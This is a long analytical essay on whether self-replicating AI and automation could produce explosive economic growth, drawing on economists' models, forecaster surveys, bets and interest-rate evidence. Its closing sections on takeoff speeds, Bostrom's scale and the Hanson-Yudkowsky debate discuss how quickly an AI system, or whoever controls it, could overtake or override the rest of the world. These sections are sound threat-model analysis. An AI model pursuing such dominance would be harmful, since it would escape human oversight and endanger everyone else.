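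Jones and Tonetti's projections assume that machines also take over research, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but income becomes infinite only around 2060, after the last bottleneck has gone. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because automation could come sooner.

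Jones and Tonetti's projections changed a great deal between their January and March drafts. In January, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and found that the acceleration would make output 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060. Growth eventually rose to at least 5 percent a year in all their scenarios. In the March draft, growth stays far below 5 percent in one scenario and explodes in another. They warn in both drafts that the numbers may change.

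Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The March scenarios suggest that the speed of automation matters at least as much, since both include bottlenecks. Even the fast scenario bases its speed on the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, so it gives little guidance about a world in which one AI system learns to do most jobs within a few years.

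### Why GDP could grow slowly while factories multiply

When some industries become more productive and others do not, the products of the lagging industries become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this cost disease. It can make GDP grow much more slowly than physical output.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services that only humans provide, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Automated factories double the output of goods every year, while the quantity of services stays the same.

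| Year | Output of goods | Share of spending on goods | GDP growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 3% |

After five years people have 32 times as many goods, but GDP has not quite doubled, and it never will unless services expand too. If half the workforce had made goods and then moved into services, the limit would be four times the original GDP instead of twice.

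GDP grows slowly here because it measures what things are worth to buyers, and another shirt is worth little to someone with a full wardrobe. Binder measures physical output instead, because military power, jobs and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds. A country that made 32 times as many drones would be far more powerful even if its GDP had not doubled.

But the table leaves out investment, which GDP includes. If half of all spending went on new machines, and factories made 60 percent more of them each year, machines alone would add 30 percentage points to GDP growth. Cost disease can keep GDP growth low during an industrial explosion only if machines become a small share of spending. Whether they do depends on who would want to keep buying them.

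### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline.

One way to check a growth forecast is to ask first how much richer people will be in 15 years. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold grows by 16.6 percent. The question can catch careless forecasts, because few people who casually predict 17 percent growth mean that output will rise a hundredfold in 30 years. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of rapid growth from self-replicating AI workers, because our sense of what growth is plausible comes from a world where nobody could manufacture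 workers.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates the whole economy quickly.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

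If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. But they are not independent, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate much of research as well.

The fifth assumption isn't necessary for a self-replicating economy once capable robots exist, because Binder estimates that such an economy would double in about a year without new technology. Research would matter more for inventing those robots within 10 to 15 years.

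People may keep paying for work that AI cannot do or that they want a person to do. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts a growing "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. He compares this change to the earlier move of 40 percent of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as examples. They add that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen close to zero, even though motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them for most uses.

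This demand would slow GDP growth, as the table shows. If human services received 90 percent of spending and did not expand, 60 percent growth in everything else would raise GDP by only 6 percent a year. Binder accepts that babysitters and singers may remain human and expensive, but replies that physical production can still grow. The sectors that have to multiply are construction, machinery, metals and energy, which do not depend on those services. His reply is sound for physical output, but it doesn't show that GDP would grow by double digits.

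**Buyers for the output.** Moll and Imas stress that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. One difference is that human workers spend their wages, while AI workers buy nothing for themselves. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people consume 80. If machines double output to 200 and people still consume 80, investment has to rise from 20 to 120 to use the rest. Companies would invest that much only if they expected buyers later, and without those buyers some of the new factories would stand idle.

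Economists have studied demand less than supply. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) criticizes studies of AI and growth for rarely addressing what the higher productivity will be for. Empiricrafting's *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, an interview with Imas, discusses whether AI could make growth negative.

People are unlikely to run out of wants soon, since giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. But those who want more may have no income once wages fall. Governments could tax the owners of machines and pay the money to everyone else, or the owners could spend more themselves. Investment could also rise, as in Caballero's model, where heavy saving lowers interest rates until companies find more projects worthwhile.

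Binder relies mainly on his argument that competition would keep reinvestment high. This argument is stronger for countries than for companies, because a government that fears its neighbour may build factories for military power, while a company gains nothing from a factory whose products it cannot sell. Binder also calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. People would then have less investment to finance, but consumption would also have to double every 20 months, and someone would have to be able to pay for it.

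Jones argues that bottlenecks may bring AI's risks forward even as they delay its benefits, because damage to one essential link can cause large losses. His example is a malicious person who uses an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

Physical destruction alone would have to be enormous to prevent rapid growth. An economy that doubled every year could replace a tenth of its machines in about two months. If attackers destroyed a tenth of its machines every year, the economy would still grow by about 80 percent a year instead of 100. An attack on the power grid or the payment system would be worse, because it could stop undamaged factories. Governments might also respond to such an attack by keeping AI systems out of important industries.

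### When the bottleneck is inside industry

A task that only people can do is a greater problem for Binder's argument if factories depend on it. Robots might be able to assemble new machines but not repair an old furnace or find a fault in a building's wiring. A shortage of people to repair furnaces could stop the growth of physical output, while still needing people for childcare would have almost no effect on it.

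Binder answers that people freed from the automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The same calculation gives the task model's ceiling of 20 at an elasticity of zero. Binder and the economists who stress bottlenecks agree on this arithmetic, but he regards the ceiling as temporary because he expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before the economy reaches it.

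Workers would have little time to retrain. In Binder's model of the switch, electricity generation doubles after about four years and again two years later. If total production grew at that pace and then doubled about once a year, it would increase 20-fold in about eight years. His argument also depends on nearly everyone learning the remaining jobs. If only a quarter of the workforce could do them, production could grow only fivefold, which would take a little over six years. Growth would then pause until people had retrained or robots had improved.

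### Physical work that machines find hard

Tasks that people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often hard for machines, while machines can do sums that most people can't. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Jones and Tonetti give the usual explanation, which is that evolution had millions of years to perfect human movement and vision but never selected for skill at chess or mathematics.

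*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model of an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power. In the main example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations and an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. Each kind of work initially accounts for half of income. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income because physical work still depends on them.

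The dates in this example are unreliable. It sets the world's computing power at 10^22 operations a year, but AI chips could perform roughly that many every second in 2025. It also assumes a workforce of only 500,000 people. With the correct computing power and the world's actual workforce, physical work could be automated after about 50 years at Bara's growth rate. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, that would take about 10 years. Even then, robots would also need enough data and good enough bodies, which extra computing power doesn't provide.

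Growth could be fast in Bara's model even if machines never learned physical work. The model has an elasticity of one between cognitive and physical work, so if half of income comes from each,

growth of output = half the growth of computing + half the growth of physical work

If the amount of physical work stayed constant, 22 percent annual growth in computing would raise output by about 10 percent a year, and 2.6-fold annual growth would raise it by about 60 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, however, unlimited cognitive work could not raise output more than 2.7-fold, even if every office worker moved to a physical job.

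A low elasticity would therefore limit growth much more if physical work is hard to automate. Construction, repair and transport could constrain an economy of AI office workers within a few years. Self-replicating factories also depend most on these jobs, so progress in robotics is a more important test of Binder's scenario than further progress in office software.

### Slow adoption

Even capable machines may spread slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan treat AI as transformative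 but not as superintelligence.

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Earlier technologies raised growth only modestly by the standards of this debate. The Bennett School estimates that broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

Binder thinks slow adoption would at worst cause a delay. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years' delay in adoption hardly matters. He expects AGI to spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like cars or trains, because employers could give it a job without redesigning the work. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

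His comparison with immigrants assumes that AI workers are as adaptable as people, which is part of what he means by AGI but isn't true of today's systems. Delay also matters much more for Moll and Imas's claim about the next 10 to 15 years than for Binder's question of what happens after full automation.

Slow adoption can lower growth as well as postpone it. If automation raises output tenfold over ten years, growth is 26 percent a year. If the same rise is spread steadily over thirty years, growth is 8 percent a year and never becomes explosive. Slow adoption has this effect mainly when existing companies have to change how they work. New automated companies could grow by reinvesting their output, without waiting for the old ones, and even investment of 0.1 percent of GDP a year would be enough to start them. They would still need land, grid connections and customers.

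### Regulation and competition between states

Governments could slow automation through building permits, safety rules for robots or laws that reserve jobs for people. Societies may also prefer to keep human judges and lawmakers even if machines could do the work. Binder agrees that regulation will slow automation but doubts it could stop it. An American state that banned robots would lose the new factories to its neighbours. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could keep every other country from importing or developing the robots.

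Suppose a self-sufficient country with 1 percent of world output began to double its physical output every year while the rest of the world grew by 2 percent a year. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in about seven years. If it started two years before a rival of equal size, it would still have four times the rival's output once the rival was growing just as fast. Governments would therefore have a strong military reason to follow the first country to allow full automation, even if their citizens preferred slower change.

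However, competition could also lead governments to restrain one another. A small country that wanted to automate would at first depend on others for lithography machines, memory chips and machine tools, and rivals that feared its growth could refuse to sell them. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. Controls on hardware become less effective as more countries learn to make it.

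Binder's argument that "someone would say yes" is more convincing about the long run than about the first years, because a country that agreed to the build-out would also need enough industry to carry it out. If only the United States and China had that much industry, an agreement between them could delay the build-out for as long as both kept to it and other countries still depended on them for supplies.

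## What forecasters expect and what growth data show

Neither the United States nor the world has yet grown unusually fast. US output rose by 2.9 percent in 2023 and 2.8 percent in 2024, according to Moeller's *NABE Projects Moderate GDP Growth in 2026 & Slower Inflation* (2025). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts average growth from 2021 to 2025 at 2.4 percent a year. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, has been rising by about 1 percent a year.

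The International Monetary Fund projected that the world economy would grow 3.1 percent in 2026, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2025). World Bank figures cited in 冷眸's Chinese article *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (2026) show productivity growth slowing from 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to about 0.8 percent in the 2020s.

Spending on AI chips and data centres added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a press figure in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion a year more than they did in 2026, an increase equal to nearly half a percent of world output. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that most macroeconomists see little risk of a recession soon, but think a collapse in AI spending would be the most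 likely cause of one.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely. The blog post *The Lag* contrasts two for 2025. According to data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, AI-related investment accounted for 39 percent of growth in the first nine months, while the chief economist of Goldman Sachs said it had added "basically zero". Imports can explain much of a gap like this. If an American company buys $1 billion worth of Taiwanese chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP.

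US productivity growth has also picked up, but Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that this began well before most companies used AI. A more likely cause is a shortage of workers, which led companies to buy labour-saving equipment.

### What self-replication would look like in the data

Spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not AI ever does useful work, and people still build the data centres. In a self-replicating economy, the output of machinery, metals, buildings and electricity would grow much faster than consumption, while employment in those industries stayed flat or fell. Income would shift from workers to the owners of machines. Only the number of AI chips is growing at close to the pace this would require, and chip makers still depend on human workers and on money from the rest of the economy.

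Growth from self-replicating AI workers would show up late in GDP. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stands still. It adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.4 in the third, too little to distinguish from normal variation. It adds about 3 points in the sixth year and 20 in the ninth. Ordinary GDP growth today therefore shows that the rapid phase has not begun, but it is weak evidence against rapid growth in the 2030s. Production of robots and machine tools would give an earlier sign than GDP.

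### The Anthropic scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change the US economy by 2030, without attaching probabilities to its scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so it comes from a company that sells AI, though the views are the researchers' own.

The main inputs are the share of tasks that AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes the work. Multiplying these together and by labour's 60 percent share of income gives roughly the gain in total factor productivity. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it 60 percent of the time, so they use it for 30 percent of all tasks, or almost half of today's cognitive work. Other inputs determine how much of this work AI does alone, how many new tasks appear for people, and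 how hard it is for an office worker to find a different kind of job.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
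| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Without AI, growth in the model would be 2 percent, so the modest scenario adds less than half a point.

More than half of the gain in the extreme scenario comes from extra capital. The capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, which by itself raises output by roughly 23 percent. Higher productivity adds 13 percent, and unemployment offsets part of the gain. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly companies can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the amount of capital by 3 percent. They acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but they expect companies to raise money worldwide for computing capacity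 and build it within a year or two.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, including robots that build robots. It also does not separate computers from other capital or model people's saving decisions. Automated research contributes almost nothing to growth, because physical tasks still limit it and discoveries do not lead to further automation. Growth of 15 percent comes from AI spreading quickly through office work. Since cognitive jobs make up only about 62 percent of employment, growth would slow once AI had spread through them, unless robots or faster research sustained it. The extreme scenario therefore does not test self-replication or set an upper limit on growth.

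Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults to estimate these inputs. The median answers produce a result close to the substantial scenario. But about 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to predict average US growth over the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. They then asked what growth would be if AI capabilities advanced slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030.

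| Median forecast of yearly growth | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2030, if AI advances rapidly | To 2050, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance on average.

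The survey's rapid case is close to the premise of this debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes robots that can perform all the tasks in autonomous factories. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Yet in this case the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, almost two decades after such robots would have become available. Binder estimates growth of 23 percent or more for a fully automated economy, even after people consume part of the output.

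The economists' reasons included slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, ageing populations, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed country. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030, but it would have to last a very long time to explain the 2050 figure. Respondents spent only about eight hours on a survey that also covered jobs, wealth and six government policies, so many may not have worked through what self-replicating factories would imply.

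The medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. For the late 2040s in the rapid case, the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth would be between 1 and 7 percent. The AI specialists' range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, enough to multiply output about 260 times. The samples may also be unrepresentative, because only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but the results changed little.

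In a later survey on AI capabilities, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Expecting rapid progress in AI evidently does not lead most forecasters to expect rapid economic growth.

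### Why the two camps do not converge

Prominent people in the AI industry make much bolder public forecasts. The economist Tom Cunningham collected predictions for 2025 to 2035 and sorted the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Among the insiders Moll and Imas quote, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, though three doublings in a decade would require only 23 percent a year.

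Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both estimates use the same formula with different inputs. Both were made in 2024 and are about AI that assists with or takes over some existing tasks, so they do not contradict a forecast about AI that can do everything.

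AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the full range of forecasts for extra annual growth at 0.1 to 30 percent. After ten years, output would be 1 percent higher than otherwise at the low end and about 13 times as large at the high end.

Cunningham thinks the camps disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) give Cunningham some support in *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91 percent of Anthropic staff, but only 39 percent of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But both groups drew a similar link between AI taking over their own work and higher unemployment.

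The different samples may explain the conflicting results. The AI specialists in the institute's survey were much closer to the economists than to Amodei or Aschenbrenner. This suggests that a collection of public statements exaggerates the divide between the two groups, since people who expect growth to stay near 2 percent have little reason to announce it.

Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic staff say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults. The staff may be generalising from work that is unusually well suited to AI, or they may be experiencing gains that will reach others later.

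Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. The essay suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Suppose one person starts with a 1 percent chance of explosive growth and another with 50 percent, and both see evidence five times as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. The first should move to 5 percent and the second to 83 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly, and a reward for agreeing would not help them determine which starting point was better.

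### The bet on 15 percent growth

Some members of the two camps have bet money on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the rise is measured from the highest level of any quarter up to a year earlier, so that recovery from a recession does not count. The population includes only human beings.

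The philosopher William MacAskill has bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have bet $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll has bet $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho has bet $200,000. At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth is worthwhile for anyone who puts its chance above 20 percent, so MacAskill need not think it likely. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll.

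In the extreme Anthropic scenario, MacAskill would win the bet by 2030 without any self-replicating robots. If he lost, that would be little evidence of what such robots could do, because they may not exist by 2033, and the economy would then need several more years to double for the first time.

An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders is a better test of self-replication. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the condition is met if either world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year by 2043. Including energy matters because factories could multiply and use far more of it while GDP grew slowly.

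### What interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up. Economists often write

real interest rate = impatience + preference for steady consumption × growth of consumption

If impatience is 1 percent and the preference for smoothing consumption is 1, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid only about 2.5 percent above inflation in 2025. Investors evidently did not think explosive growth was likely before their bonds matured.

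But bond prices are a poor guide to smaller probabilities. Suppose rates stay at 2.5 percent for ten years and then jump to 30 percent. If investors were certain of this, a 30-year bond would yield about 21 percent. If they gave it a 10 percent chance, the bond's price would fall by only about a tenth, since the bond would keep its full value in the other nine cases. Its yield would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 percent. Even a 50 percent chance would raise the yield only to 4.8 percent. Changes in government borrowing could hide movements much smaller than that.

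Rapid growth may also raise interest rates less than the formula implies, for instance if heavy saving holds them down, as in Caballero's model. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, the net return to capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent while the economy grows at 15 percent. Investors could also be wrong, and their error could persist because anyone who bet against them might wait decades for a profit.

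### The fastest growth on record

| Economy or forecast | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021–2025 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Median economist for the late 2040s, if AI advances rapidly | 3.5% | 20 years |
| United States, 1951–1973 | 4.1% | 17 years |
| Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| China in its fastest decades | about 10% | 7 years |
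| Threshold in the MacAskill–Moll bet | 15% | 5 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |

The Bennett School of Public Policy compares the extreme Anthropic scenario to China's growth over a quarter of a century, but the scenario is more unusual than this comparison suggests. Growth of 10 percent a year, roughly China's rate, multiplies output about 11-fold in 25 years, while the scenario's 15.4 percent multiplies it 36-fold. Small countries have occasionally grown faster than China, as Guyana did in the early 2020s after foreign companies developed its offshore oil, but they relied on equipment and skills from much larger economies.

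One participant in Asterisk's debate about explosive growth, *The Great Inflection?*, accepts that past double-digit growth makes a repeat more plausible, but objects that economists do not attribute any of these episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. China's growth is still a partial precedent for self-replication, because it came largely from building more factories with methods that already existed elsewhere. China staffed these factories with hundreds of millions of former farm workers, and its growth slowed as fewer people were left on farms to move.

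## What replicating AI implies for fast or gradual takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a widely used economic test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve much faster growth than China's fastest, which doubled output about every seven years. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, so "gradual" describes such a takeoff better than "slow".

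He expected a gradual takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. Someone would therefore build AI slightly worse than AGI first, and that AI would already transform the economy and bring great military power. Bottlenecks weaken this argument, because if most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, AI slightly worse than AGI could be worth far less than AGI.

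AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff more loosely as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. It cites an older scale from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale can apply to AI's capabilities or power as well as to output. For capabilities, it measures how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, and for power, how soon an AI system, or whoever controls it, could override everyone else. The same events could be a fast takeoff in capabilities and a gradual one in output.

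### A gradual takeoff can look fast

A comment on the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If AI output starts at a little over 1 percent of human output, it matches human output after four years, by which time total output has doubled. In the fifth year AI output triples again, which doubles total output. This takeoff is gradual by Christiano's test, even though AI was a negligible part of the economy five years earlier.

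If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only about half as much as people. Total output would have risen by about two thirds in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast. Assuming that human output grows by 3 percent a year, takeoff is fast if the AI sector doubles in less than about seven months and gradual if it takes longer.

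In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, energy production doubles about four years after full automation and again about two years later. If it then doubled every year, it would reach 64 times its starting level ten years after full automation. Even then, the takeoff would be gradual by Christiano's test and moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Binder's model covers only the United States, but the test applies to the world. If the automating country started with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, world output would take a little over six years to double. The takeoff would then look even more gradual.

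Better production methods could change the result. Binder estimates that factories redesigned around robots would double every four to eight months, a range that includes the seven-month threshold, although consumption would make those times roughly twice as long. If people spent most of their money on human services, GDP might never double in a year, however quickly factories multiplied, and the test would then give no result.

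### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where growth would happen

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue over whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Most of the book consists of blog posts they wrote in late 2008.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth far faster than today's. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to three months. Yudkowsky objected to forecasting one doubling time for the next great innovation, whatever it was. He thought drugs that each added five points of IQ might shorten the doubling time to seven years,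 but AI that redesigned itself could make output double much faster than once a month.

They disagreed mainly about whether the growth would spread. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own tools to build better ones. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating any industry. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

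Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the process unchanged, because human brains still did the inventing. He argued that evolution produced better animals without much improving evolution itself, and that people produced better technology without redesigning their brains. In his account, an AI able to rewrite its own code would improve its ability to invent as well as its inventions. He added "recursivity" to Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull ahead. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work.

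Hanson answered that this theory was untested and fit history poorly. Farming and industry seem to have raised growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, although neither changed the human brain. He also doubted that a system that could change itself would know which changes to make. *Tracing the steps*, a set of notes on the dispute, records his point that Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early but did not take over the world.

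Self-replicating factories fit Hanson's view of takeoff better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson expected a leader's advantage to shrink when firms need inputs from one another and when knowledge leaks. A robot factory depends on mines, chip plants and power stations, so its owner would have to share the gains with many suppliers. Automated software research is closer to Yudkowsky's view, because one company can run the whole research cycle in its own data centres.

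Hanson's position has lost some relevance because he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for a gradual takeoff, though Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Why industry would probably start later

Davidson and Hadshar, in their research note for Forethought, expect AI to speed up its own development before factories begin to multiply. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work and doesn't involve physical complications such as slippery floors or worn bolts. AI can also learn from the documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that office work produces, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

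They also expect industry to grow more slowly once it starts, for two reasons. First, robot technology improves more slowly. Computation per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while they guess that robots take one to four years to become twice as efficient. Second, the industrial feedback loop has a longer delay. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

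The delay is the stronger reason, because AI engineers could narrow the gap in rates of improvement by working on robots, but they would still have to wait for buildings and machine tools. Starting later doesn't make the industrial explosion less likely, however. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for self-reinforcing growth stronger in physical industry than in software. Factories can multiply without new ideas, while a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips needs returns to research above one.

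### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) reject this order of events in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that private and public research together raised US productivity by about 0.4 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Output per worker grew by about 1.9 percent a year, so research explains about a fifth of the increase. Additional capital explains around half, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. Since the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, they expect AI companies to earn far more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research.

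They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could do most other jobs too.

They also do not expect AI research alone to cause runaway progress, because researchers need computing power for experiments. If thought could substitute for experiments only as easily as labour does for capital in US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

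Their accounting is better evidence about profits than about takeoff, because it covers decades when the number of researchers grew slowly, whereas AI could multiply research effort many times within a few years. Medicine is also a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because success is easy to measure and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

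Events since 2025 support Chan and colleagues' view of which work AI would automate first. AI already does a growing share of AI companies' research, while robots can do only a few factory jobs. But AI research has not yet become self-sustaining, and Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments could explain why it might stall.

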